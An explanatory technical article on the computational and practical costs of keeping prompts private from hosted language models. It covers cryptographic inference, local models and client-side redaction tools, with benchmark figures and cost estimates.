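# The computational cost of keeping prompts private from a hosted language model

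## What a hosted model sees and what ordinary inference costs

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The strongest models are too large for most people's machines, so people mostly use them as a hosted service. The client (the user's device or server) sends a text, called the prompt, over the internet to the host (the company that operates the model). The host runs the model on the prompt and sends back the answer.

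With ordinary hosted inference, the host can read the prompt. Engineers and cryptographers have proposed various ways to keep it private. A user can run a smaller model at home, remove names and figures from the text before sending it, or hide the real question among decoys. Cryptographic protocols let the host compute on data it cannot read, and some processors can isolate a computation from the machine's operator. Almost all of these methods add overhead, ranging from slight to a factor of ten thousand or more. The overhead factor is the computational cost of a protected run divided by that of plain inference, which is the same run with no protection.

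### The path of a prompt

The connection between client and host is encrypted only as far as the host's servers, where software decrypts the text, splits it into tokens, converts the tokens to numbers and passes them to a graphics processor (GPU). Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 protected systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and note that a standard cloud deployment fully exposes the user's input and every intermediate value to the provider. The host also has the answer it produces. It can log any of this data, and a court can order it to hand over the logs.

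A lawsuit can force a provider to keep prompts it would otherwise delete. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. In 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted ones, along with most content sent through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but the company continued to store some material from April to September of that year.

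The publishers asked to examine logs of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to search those and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for all 20 million in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample reached back to December 2022, so some of the prompts were three years old when Stein ruled.

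None of this required misconduct by anyone at OpenAI, which fought the orders and lost. Police also demand user data, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 demands for content in the second half of 2025, 62 of which led to disclosure, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such demands for the first half of 2026.

The preservation order did not apply to business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI stores none of their data. Even under such an agreement, the host has the readable prompt while the model runs, and the client has to trust the host's account of what happens to it.

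### Two adversaries

Both the host and whoever reads the model's output might learn something from a private prompt, and a defence against one is usually no defence against the other. Suppose a clinic puts patient notes into a prompt and publishes the summary that comes back. Perfect encryption could keep the host from learning anything in the notes, but the summary might still contain a patient's name. The host could also read all the notes even if the summary revealed nothing about the patients.

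Most work on private inference concerns the host, and most of it assumes a semi-honest host, which follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious host may send false messages or run different code, and protocols that withstand this require substantially more computation. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) defend the weaker assumption by arguing that a host caught tampering would lose its customers' trust and its business. The assumption also fits the court case fairly well, since a company that runs its service properly and keeps records behaves much like a semi-honest host, but it is a poor fit for an intruder who has taken over the host's machines.

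A cryptographic guarantee against the host typically covers any two prompts of the same length whose answers also have the same length. If the client sends one of them, no feasible computation on the host's view (everything it receives and computes) can reveal which one. Huang and colleagues state the guarantee in this form for their own system.

Differential privacy is a more gradual promise. It applies to a procedure $M$ that involves some randomness, and it bounds how much an observer's view can change when the private input changes. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

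$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ the observer learns nothing about which input was used. With $\varepsilon = 1$ any observation can be at most about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under the other. With $\varepsilon = 10$ the permitted ratio is about 22,000, and the bound rules out very little. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on whether "neighbouring" inputs may differ in one word, in one document or in everything. The definition applies to either adversary. A client can randomise the text before the host receives it, or a system can randomise the choice of output tokens to limit what a reader infers. Both methods tend to make the answers worse, which encryption does not do by itself.

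### Inside one layer

Any system that runs a language model on hidden data has to reproduce the model's arithmetic, and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through layers that have the same structure but different weights (the numbers set by training, also called parameters). Meta's Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, and each of its vectors contains 4,096 numbers.

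A layer first brings its input to a standard scale. Layer normalisation does this with

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+b_i ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root of the average square.

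Attention comes next, the step in which tokens draw information from one another. With the normalised vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, the layer computes queries, keys and values,

$$Q = XW_Q,\qquad K = XW_K,\qquad V = XW_V,$$

and combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. A mask removes later tokens, so each token receives a weighted average of its own value and those of the tokens before it. Llama-3-8B does this in 32 parallel "heads" and then mixes the results with one more weight matrix.

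After a second normalisation, a feed-forward block treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix into a much wider one, applies a smooth bend to every entry, and multiplies it back down. The bend is usually one of two functions:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both stay near zero for large negative inputs and near $x$ for large positive ones. Llama models use SiLU, and multiply the result entry by entry with a second projection of the same vector. Attention and the feed-forward block each add their output to what came in.

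Ordinary inference is matrix multiplication except for softmax, GELU or SiLU, and the normalisations, which are called non-linear functions. These make up little of the computation. One layer of Llama-3-8B performs about 218 million multiplications by weights for each token. With a thousand tokens of context, its non-linear functions operate on about 55,000 numbers per token, or one for every 4,000 multiplications. Das and colleagues describe how cryptography reverses this, so that the non-linear functions account for most of the overhead and multiplying by a weight matrix adds comparatively little.

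### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Inference has two phases, prefill and decoding, which strain different parts of the hardware. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together. It can use each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds of tokens, so the limit is usually how fast the chip can calculate. Decoding then produces the answer one token at a time. In the loop described in *Framing LLM Inference*, the GPU runs the newest token through all the layers, scores every token in the vocabulary, samples one, and repeats until the model generates a stop token or reaches a length limit. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call decoding inherently sequential and, on today's chips, limited by memory.

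Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the server stores them in the KV cache, which grows by a fixed number of bytes with each token. For Llama-3-8B, that is two vectors (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or 128 KiB per token. Larger models need more. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives a figure of 20 GiB for a 64,000-token prompt, about the length of a 200-page book.

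### The baseline for an 8-billion-parameter model

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with eight billion weights performs about 16 billion operations. This count excludes attention, which adds comparatively little work when the context is short. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the model occupies 16 GB.

A common data-centre GPU, Nvidia's H100, has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 3.35 TB per second, in the specifications that You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, list for their test machines. A decoding step has to read every weight once, so it takes at least

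$$\frac{16\ \text{GB}}{3350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 4.8\ \text{ms},$$

or roughly 200 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic would take about 0.016 ms. The processor thus spends well over 99 per cent of the step waiting for memory. Prefill looks quite different: a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 16 trillion operations, which is about 16 ms of work at the chip's peak rate.

You et al. ran prefill for 128 private tokens on Llama-3-8B under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. This took 94.5 seconds on one H100. Plain prefill of so short a prompt is still limited by the time needed to read the weights, so its minimum is again about 5 ms. The encrypted run took close to 20,000 times as long as that minimum.

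### Sharing one reading of the weights

Operators use batching to avoid leaving a GPU idle for 99 per cent of the time. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it applies that weight to the newest token of many different users before fetching the next. The 16 GB is therefore read once per step, however many users share the batch. *How fast can an LLM go?* estimates that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for the matrix products at about 295 tokens per step.

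Each conversation, however, has its own KV cache, and the GPU must read all of these caches at each step. If every user has 2,000 tokens of context, which takes up 0.26 GB of cache, the lower limits on an H100 are as follows.

| Users in the batch | Memory read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | GPU time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 GB | 4.9 ms | 206 | 4.9 ms |
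| 8 | 18.1 GB | 5.4 ms | 1,480 | 0.68 ms |
| 64 | 32.8 GB | 9.8 ms | 6,540 | 0.15 ms |
| 200 | 68.4 GB | 20.4 ms | 9,790 | 0.10 ms |

With 64 users, each person waits twice as long for a token, but the GPU time per token falls by a factor of about thirty. Long contexts reduce this gain. Two conversations of 64,000 tokens each would add more to every step than the weights do, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that memory bandwidth limits attention during decoding at any batch size.

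The baseline for plain inference on this model depends on whether one measures delay or hardware use. One user waits about 5 ms per token, but each token takes perhaps a thirtieth of that in hardware time because users share the machine. A private scheme that requires a separate machine or a separate copy of the model for each user loses that factor of thirty, even before the cryptography adds any computation.

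### Why hiding the data costs more

Some defences change only what the client sends. If the client deletes a name from the prompt, the host runs plain inference on the edited text and can still use every computational saving described above. Defences that hide the data during the computation are more constrained. The host can see the sequence of operations it performs, so that sequence must not depend on the data if the host is to learn nothing about it.

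Many steps in an ordinary program depend on the data. For example, a program might compute $u$ if a number is positive and $v$ otherwise. A host that sees which branch ran learns whether the number is positive. The private version computes both branches, even though it needs only one, and combines them as $s\,u + (1-s)\,v$, where $s$ is a hidden 1 or 0. The exponential in softmax also requires extra work. A processor can look it up in a table or use a special circuit, but a cryptographic scheme that offers only addition and multiplication has to build it from the same sequence of those operations for every input. Each hidden addition or multiplication also takes more computation than a plain one, and long sequences under homomorphic encryption require bootstrapping, a computationally intensive refresh of the encrypted numbers.

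A basic transformer loses less efficiency to this rule than most software would, because it performs the same matrix products whatever the words are. The system built by You and colleagues can even record GPU operations in advance and replay them for each request. The larger losses come from limits on the shortcuts that make modern serving efficient.

One of these is the mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 such experts, uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters for any one token, according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026). The choice of experts depends on the text and reveals much of it. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the expert selections alone, and it recovered 91.2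 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise to the selections reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Running every expert for every token would eliminate it, but would take about nineteen times the arithmetic. Some protocols instead hide which expert runs, using less computation.

Keeping prompts private also limits the reuse of computation between users. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions or the same document. Serving programs such as SGLang, which *LLM inference stack part 3* (2026) recommends for this kind of traffic, keep the KV cache of a shared opening so that the next request can skip that part of prefill. To do this, the host has to detect that two prompts start the same way, which reveals something about both. The host can still reuse the cache for an opening that is already public, such as a published set of instructions, but it can't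 do so for a private document that a hundred colleagues each ask about unless they all agree to share a cache the host can't read.

An ordinary server stops generating when the stop token appears. If the host cannot read the tokens, either the client tells it when the answer is complete, which reveals the answer's length, or the computation runs to a fixed limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a 100-token answer takes ten times as many steps as it needs.

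Das and colleagues point out that even with encrypted inputs and weights, a system can reveal the sequence length, the number of tokens, the batch size and the volume of communication. They add that papers treat this leak inconsistently, with some modelling it and others leaving it out. Most designers accept it. Because of this leak, the guarantee of Huang and colleagues covers only prompts of equal length with answers of equal length. The length of a rambling question reveals little about its content, but if the host knows that the prompt is one of five standard contracts, the length may well identify which one. Padding every prompt up to a standard size helps, but rounding 1,100 tokens up to 2,048 nearly doubles the work of prefill.

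### What the overhead consists of

A protected run can require more computation, send more data and take longer. These increases are not proportional to one another, so each needs its own overhead factor. Plain inference sends very little data, about five kilobytes for a 1,000-token prompt, and takes a single round, meaning one exchange of messages that must finish before the computation can continue. Homomorphic encryption can also use one round, and its overhead is mainly in computation. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result without showing each other their inputs, uses lighter arithmetic but sends far more data and needs many rounds, mainly for the non-linear functions.

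Faster chips do not shorten the time a protocol spends waiting for messages to travel between machines. Suppose a protocol needs 1,000 rounds of communication per token. If both machines are in the same data centre and a round trip takes 0.1 ms, the waiting adds 0.1 seconds per token, which is 20 times the 5 ms of a plain decoding step. If one machine is in a home, the other is in a distant data centre and a round trip takes 40 ms, the waiting adds 40 seconds per token, or 8,000 times the plain decoding step.

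## Running the whole model on the user's own machine

When the user's own machine runs the whole model, there is no host to hide the prompt from. The machine performs ordinary inference, without sending data over the network or waiting for rounds of communication. The main drawback is a weaker model, and the hardware also sits idle for much of the day.

### What fits, and how fast it runs

Local inference requires an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Users generally shrink it by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from 16 GB to 4 GB. Actual files are a little larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-9B that Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) used in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*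 takes up 5.6 GB, or about five bits per weight.

Quantisation reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-14B on graduate-level exam questions and found that its score fell from 54.5 per cent at 16 bits to 49.0 per cent at 4 bits. The compressed model, at about 7 GB, still scored slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter version at 16 bits, which needs 8 GB. Running the largest model that fits after compression therefore usually makes sense.

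As in a data centre, decoding for a single user can go no faster than the machine reads the weights. A laptop that reads 200 GB per second can therefore produce at most

$$\frac{200\ \text{GB/s}}{4\ \text{GB}} = 50\ \text{tokens per second}.$$

The same division gives these limits for other hardware:

| Device | Memory | Reading speed | Limit for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
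| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 15 tokens/s |
| Apple M4 Max (desktop) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 137 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming GPU) | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 450 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H100 (data-centre GPU) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 840 tokens/s |

Measured times follow this pattern fairly closely. The M4 Max reads memory nine times as fast as the iPhone. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter model on both, it took an average of 3.5 seconds to answer on the M4 Max and 36.8 seconds on the iPhone. Very small models are quick even on modest hardware. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) reports a test for a mobile health application in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model generated about 80 tokens per second and a 2-billion-parameter model generated 32 to 36.

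Long texts slow generation because the machine has to read the KV cache as well as the weights at each step. At 128 KiB per token, Llama-3-8B's cache for 32,000 tokens of context takes up about 4.2 GB, more than the compressed weights, and the laptop's limit drops from 50 tokens per second to about 24. Long texts also slow prefill, which depends on how fast the chip calculates. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) sent eight prompts of 8,000 tokens at once to an 8-billion-parameter model. A $2,000 RTX 5090 began answering after 0.45 seconds, while a $500 RTX 5060 Ti took 9.7 seconds.

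The new desktops and laptops that Nvidia, AMD and others sell for local AI have up to 128 GB of memory, according to *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026). That is enough for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that takes up about 60 GB, but far too little for a trillion-parameter model, which needs about 500 GB at 4 bits.

A mixture-of-experts model can run faster than a dense model of the same size, but it needs as much memory. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the machine would read 27.5 GB per token, so one with the M4 Max's memory speed could in principle reach 20 tokens per second. It would still have to hold all 550 GB in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, estimates that a private machine for the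 largest open models costs £30,000 to £40,000.

### Reading the weights for one person

A data centre reads the weights once for a whole batch of users, while a personal machine reads them for one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect of batching on energy use with a B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU. With Qwen3-8B, a query took 6,449 joules when the GPU processed it alone and 548 joules in a batch of 64.

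A personal machine doesn't get this factor of twelve, and its chip is usually less efficient to begin with. The same team's figures for accuracy per joule imply that one query takes about 15,100 joules on the M4 Max. Running this model at home therefore takes about 28 times as much energy per query as running it on a well-filled B200. These measurements cover only the GPUs, not cooling or the rest of either machine. At home, 15,100 joules of electricity costs only about a twentieth of a US cent.

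The hardware costs much more than the electricity. If someone buys the $2,000 RTX 5090, keeps it for two years and generates 50,000 tokens a day, the card runs for a few minutes each day and its purchase price comes to about $55 per million tokens. Knoop and Holtmann put the price of GPT-5 nano, a small hosted model of roughly comparable ability, at $0.23 per million tokens in January 2026. By that measure, the private user pays about 240 times as much. Someone who already owns a suitable laptop pays only for the electricity.

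### An organisation's own server

A company or hospital can recover much of the loss by letting its staff share a machine. Its administrators can then read the prompts, but no outside company can. Knoop and Holtmann ran Qwen3-8B at 4 bits on a single RTX 5090 and varied the load:

| Typical prompt | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, all users | Watt-hours per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
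| 8,000 tokens | 8 | 411 | 239 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16 | 889 | 83 |
| 2,000 tokens | 64 | 1,683 | 54 |
| 256 tokens | 64 | 4,678 | 18 |

Going from 16 to 64 users cut the energy per token by a third, although each user's speed fell by half, to 28 tokens per second. Prompt length affected energy use more than the number of users did, and prompts of 32,000 tokens raised it to 1,146 watt-hours per million tokens.

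Whether such a server saves money depends almost entirely on how busy it is. Knoop and Holtmann divide the price of the hardware by the daily saving,

$$T = \frac{C}{V\,(p_{\text{host}} - p_{\text{own}})},$$

where $C$ is the purchase price, $V$ the number of tokens per day, and the two $p$ terms are the host's price and the organisation's own electricity cost per token. At 30 million tokens a day, the RTX 5090 pays for itself against GPT-5 nano in 292 days. At one million a day it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. They describe 30 million as moderate use by a small team, but it amounts to about 350 tokens every second, day and night, which seems plausible only if software sends most of the requests.

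Compared with an expensive hosted model such as Claude Opus 4.5, at $15 per million tokens, the same card pays for itself in four days at the higher volume, but only if an 8-billion-parameter model can do the same work, which is sometimes the case. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) reports that a professional GPU paid for itself within two or three months at a small software firm. Ellis still does not trust the local model unsupervised, because it invents things and gets stuck in endless loops, especially after heavy quantisation.

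### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An organisation cannot run the best closed models on its own machines, whatever its budget, because their developers do not release the weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind closed models, and the strongest American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka took each model's score on an index of benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. Developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

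Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the October gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

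A lag of three or four months is small for most purposes, but it applies to models that need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and most individuals who use these models do so through a hosting company. Hegghammer, an academic who works with jihadi propaganda, spent £1,500 on two used GPUs in 2024, partly to process such material safely. By October 2026 he had returned to using a host, running almost everything on an open-weight model in a commercial data centre.

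### What a consumer device can answer

Models small enough to run on a personal machine are further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model that could run on a single gaming GPU matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

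Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to measure directly how many queries such models can handle. They collected about a million queries, half of them real prompts sent to ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning problems. On the real prompts, a local model succeeded if a language model judged its answer at least as good as the one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. On the reasoning problems, its answer had to agree with a reference solution.

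| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Real chat prompts | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 50.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 GB | 77.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Best closed model tested | not public | 89.5% | 82.9% |

On everyday chat, a 60 GB model was about as good as the best closed model of late 2025, while a 4 GB model was much worse. None of the local models came close to the closed model on reasoning. On average across these queries and two sets of exam questions, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 57.5 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B on about 71 per cent.

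The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7 per cent, but it counts a query as answered if any of more than 20 local models got it right. To match it, a user would need all those models and a way of knowing in advance which one to use for each query. The figures for single models are a better guide to what one person can expect, although they are a year old and local models have been improving fast. The best local model available succeeded on 23 per cent of the queries in 2023, 49 per cent in 2024 and 71 per cent in 2025.

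Hegghammer's experience in October 2026 broadly matches this. The strongest model that ran well on his two GPUs had 27 billion parameters, produced more than 50 tokens per second and could do perhaps 70 per cent of the tasks he used AI agents for. He often could not tell beforehand whether it could handle a particular task, so he was reluctant to use it for anything urgent and important.

Models small enough to run on a phone also fail in ways that large ones rarely do. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a mobile word game, describes such failures when the model is asked for output in JSON, a standard data format. The model may translate the field names into another language, stop halfway or return a valid file with the wrong contents. The developers had to write a lot of extra code to handle these errors.

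Narrow tasks suit local models much better. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), Chuang, Mody and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 annotated notes to extract 19 kinds of information from dental records that could not leave the institution. On 1,000 other notes, it reached an F1 score of 0.864, where 1 would mean it found every item and reported nothing false. Supplying the facts along with the question helps too. In *As We May Search* (2026), small models on a laptop answered factual questions from passages retrieved by a search program. The best of them came within four percentage points of GPT-4o mini, an older hosted model, in how often its answer contained the correct one.

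### Leaks without a host

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether prompts stay confidential in popular programs for running models locally. They put a unique random code in each prompt and later searched for it in places where it should no longer have been. They also monitored the network and saw no prompts leaving the machine. Loading a model file also seemed safe, since they fed the loader more than 12 million test inputs, many deliberately malformed, and found no failures.

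After twelve people had used the same running program in turn, its memory still held readable prompts from eleven of them. The software copies a prompt many times while preparing it for the model, then releases the memory without erasing it. A patch that wiped some of these copies removed 69 per cent of the recoverable text but left the same number of people exposed. Erasing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6 per cent, so the difficulty was in finding every copy rather than in the computation.

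By default, one of the two desktop applications examined wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where they were still readable days later. Changing a setting stopped this. The other application left no such record.

The most serious failures occurred on servers with several users. In all 200 trials, one user with a valid password could load a conversation that another user had saved. Response times also leaked information, because the server answered faster when it could reuse the KV cache from the opening of an earlier prompt. A user could therefore test whether somebody else had sent a particular text.

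How much these leaks matter depends on the user. On a laptop with a single owner, the flaws in shared servers hardly matter, and reading the program's memory requires malicious software already running under the owner's account, which could probably do worse things. The log is a more ordinary risk, because anyone who obtains the disk can read it, and a court can order a company to produce its records, as one ordered OpenAI to produce chat logs. For a user who wants no host at all, running the model locally is necessary but not enough. The software must also erase or protect what it stores and prevent users from seeing each other's data, and the owner has to block outside access to the machine. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 installations of Ollama, one of the programs they tested, that were reachable from the public internet.

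## Removing private details locally before a prompt is sent

A user who needs a stronger model than their device can run may still be able to keep the private parts of a prompt on that device. Local software edits the prompt, the host runs ordinary inference on the edited version, and the local software adjusts the reply to account for the edits. The main difficulty is choosing edits that protect private details without making the answer worse.

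The simplest edit is redaction, which replaces each private item with a label such as "[PERSON]". In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tested redaction on 237 real ChatGPT prompts containing names, employers and other personal details. A language model compared new answers from GPT-4o-mini with the original ones, and rated the new answers at least as good for 88.2 per cent of the full prompts but only 77.2 per cent of the redacted ones.

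### Swapping names and numbers

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that replaces private details with false ones instead of labels. "Sarah Chen" becomes "Ashley Wise", and a social security number becomes another well-formed number. The program puts the real values back when the reply arrives.

The system looks for private details in three stages. PatternScan finds items with a fixed form, such as email addresses and card numbers, and verifies each card number's check digit to avoid flagging product serial numbers as card numbers. EntityTrace then uses spaCy, a standard text-analysis library, to find the names of people, places and organisations. Names that spaCy identifies with low confidence go to ContextGuard, a neural network with 66 million parameters, which also searches for anything the first two stages missed.

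The program draws a random substitute of the same type for each private detail and keeps the pairs in an encrypted file on the device. It also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with the real details to show the user and one with the substitutes to send to the host. It needs the second copy because a chat program resends the whole conversation with each new question, which would otherwise send the real names to the host. To restore the real details in a reply, the program searches for exact matches to the substitutes, then for parts of a name (the model may write just "Ashley"), then for near matches.

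On a laptop with Apple's M2 Pro chip, these steps took an average of 25.89 ms per query, of which spaCy used 24.60 ms. Presidio, Microsoft's widely used tool for detecting and redacting personal data, took 23.5 ms on the same machine. Jathanna estimates that a hosted model typically takes 600 to 2,000 ms to reply, so the steps add about 1 to 4 per cent to that time.

To measure leakage, Jathanna gave Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, 100 messages in which private details had been replaced with false ones, and told it that the details were false. The model recovered none of the 196 real values, compared with three from the messages redacted by Presidio. Zero was almost guaranteed for the messages with false details, because nobody can work out a real number from a random one. The test also does not show whether the rest of a message identifies its writer.

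The detector may also be less accurate than these results suggest, because a language model wrote the 1,124 test queries and Jathanna tuned the detector's thresholds on those same queries. In the paper's worked example, a letter from a tenant to a landlord, the program replaces the tenant's name, number and address but leaves the landlord's name, "Mr. Thompson", unchanged.

Jathanna measured how similar each edited query was in meaning to the original, but not the quality of the answers. The similarity, measured by BERTScore, was 94.85 per cent when private details were replaced with false ones and 81.59 per cent when they were replaced with labels. A query can score well and still get a bad answer, for example if the false town is in a state with different laws.

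### Sending only what the task needs

Li and colleagues had already tried using a language model to do the editing. In PAPILLON, a model on the user's machine reads the private prompt, writes a new one for the hosted model, and combines the hosted model's reply with the original prompt. For example, a prompt about applying to a named company in a named city becomes a request for a formal application email to an unnamed company.

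With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the hosted model, the answers were good enough for 85.5 per cent of prompts, and 7.5 per cent of the private items still reached the host. The host's bill for the test set rose from $0.063 to $0.076 because the replies got longer, even though the prompts got shorter. Involving the host improved the results only slightly, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.5 per cent when it answered the same prompts alone. The local model also garbled some requests. When one user wanted an email rewritten, it sent the host a question about cheap transport.

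*PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this rewriting into smaller decisions. Its system, PrivScope, is meant for an AI agent that runs on the user's device, keeps a profile and a history of earlier tasks, and calls a hosted model for help. Such an agent tends to send too much. For example, a request to find a dentist may include the user's insurance number and calendar.

PrivScope first splits the agent's message into items and records where each one came from. Names, phone numbers, account numbers and payment details go into a table that stays on the device. A local language model then labels each remaining item as needed or not needed by the host, with a confidence score. Items with low scores stay on the device. Anything from an earlier task also stays there, unless the user's current request clearly refers to it.

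PrivScope makes the items that the host needs less precise before they leave the device. It can express a location as a region, a city, a neighbourhood or an exact address, and "tooth pain" as a dental concern or just a health concern. Trials run beforehand determine how precise each kind of item has to be for each kind of task. The host sends back a list of candidates, such as dentists in the right city, and the device chooses among them using the user's exact address and calendar.

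Seeam and colleagues timed PrivScope with five local models, also on a laptop with an M2 Pro:

| Local model | Parameters | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 3.13 s |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 3.81 s |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.89 s |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 6.45 s |
| Phi3 | 3.8 billion | 9.65 s |

Splitting the message takes less than 2 per cent of this time. The two steps in which the local model writes out its decisions token by token take the rest. The M2 Pro reads memory at 200 GB per second, so a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can generate at most about 130 tokens per second. Generating a label and a confidence score for each of a dozen items can easily take two seconds.

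Phi3 was the slowest model despite being the second smallest. In these tests, the same local model also composed the agent's message before PrivScope edited it, and phi3 wrote long, descriptive messages with more items to label and generalise. Qwen2.5 has nearly twice as many parameters but wrote compact messages. Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Guarding Your Conversations* when they had phi3.5 and another local model reword health questions. Both models added unrequested details until the researchers told them to be brief.

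The test set was 100 synthetic requests for medical appointments. An attacking model was given only what the host would receive and guessed the private values, and a second model gave each guess full, half or no marks. Three more models judged whether the host's reply was usable. The table shows the results with Llama 3.2 on the device and GPT-4o-mini at the host. "Same candidates" is the share of clinics and doctors the host found with the unedited message that it also found with the edited one.

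| Treatment of the message | Added delay | Private values recovered | Usable replies | Same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 64.3% | 87% | |
| Presidio | 0.04 s | 29.3% | 73% | 25.5% |
| Rewriting in one step | 2.03 s | 39.6% | 86% | 49.9% |
| PrivScope | 3.13 s | 23.1% | 82% | 54.1% |

PrivScope leaked the least private information and kept most of the usefulness, but in 88 per cent of tasks at least one private fact still reached the host, either exactly or in an equally specific form. Without protection, this happened in 96 per cent of tasks.

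### One prompt through both systems

Suppose someone types: "I'm the only taxidermist in Elk Fork, Montana. My right hand has trembled for three months. Find me a neurologist who can see me before 14 March." Elk Fork is an invented town of 900 people. Anyone who looked up taxidermists there would identify the writer at once, even though the prompt contains no name.

Going by its published rules, SurrogateShield's PatternScan would find nothing in this prompt. EntityTrace should recognise the place names and replace them, so the host would receive a prompt about the only taxidermist in, say, Springfield, and would look for neurologists in the wrong place. The program also has a mode for local searches, such as those for restaurants and pharmacies, that leaves the town unchanged. If this prompt triggered that mode, the host would receive both the real town and the job.

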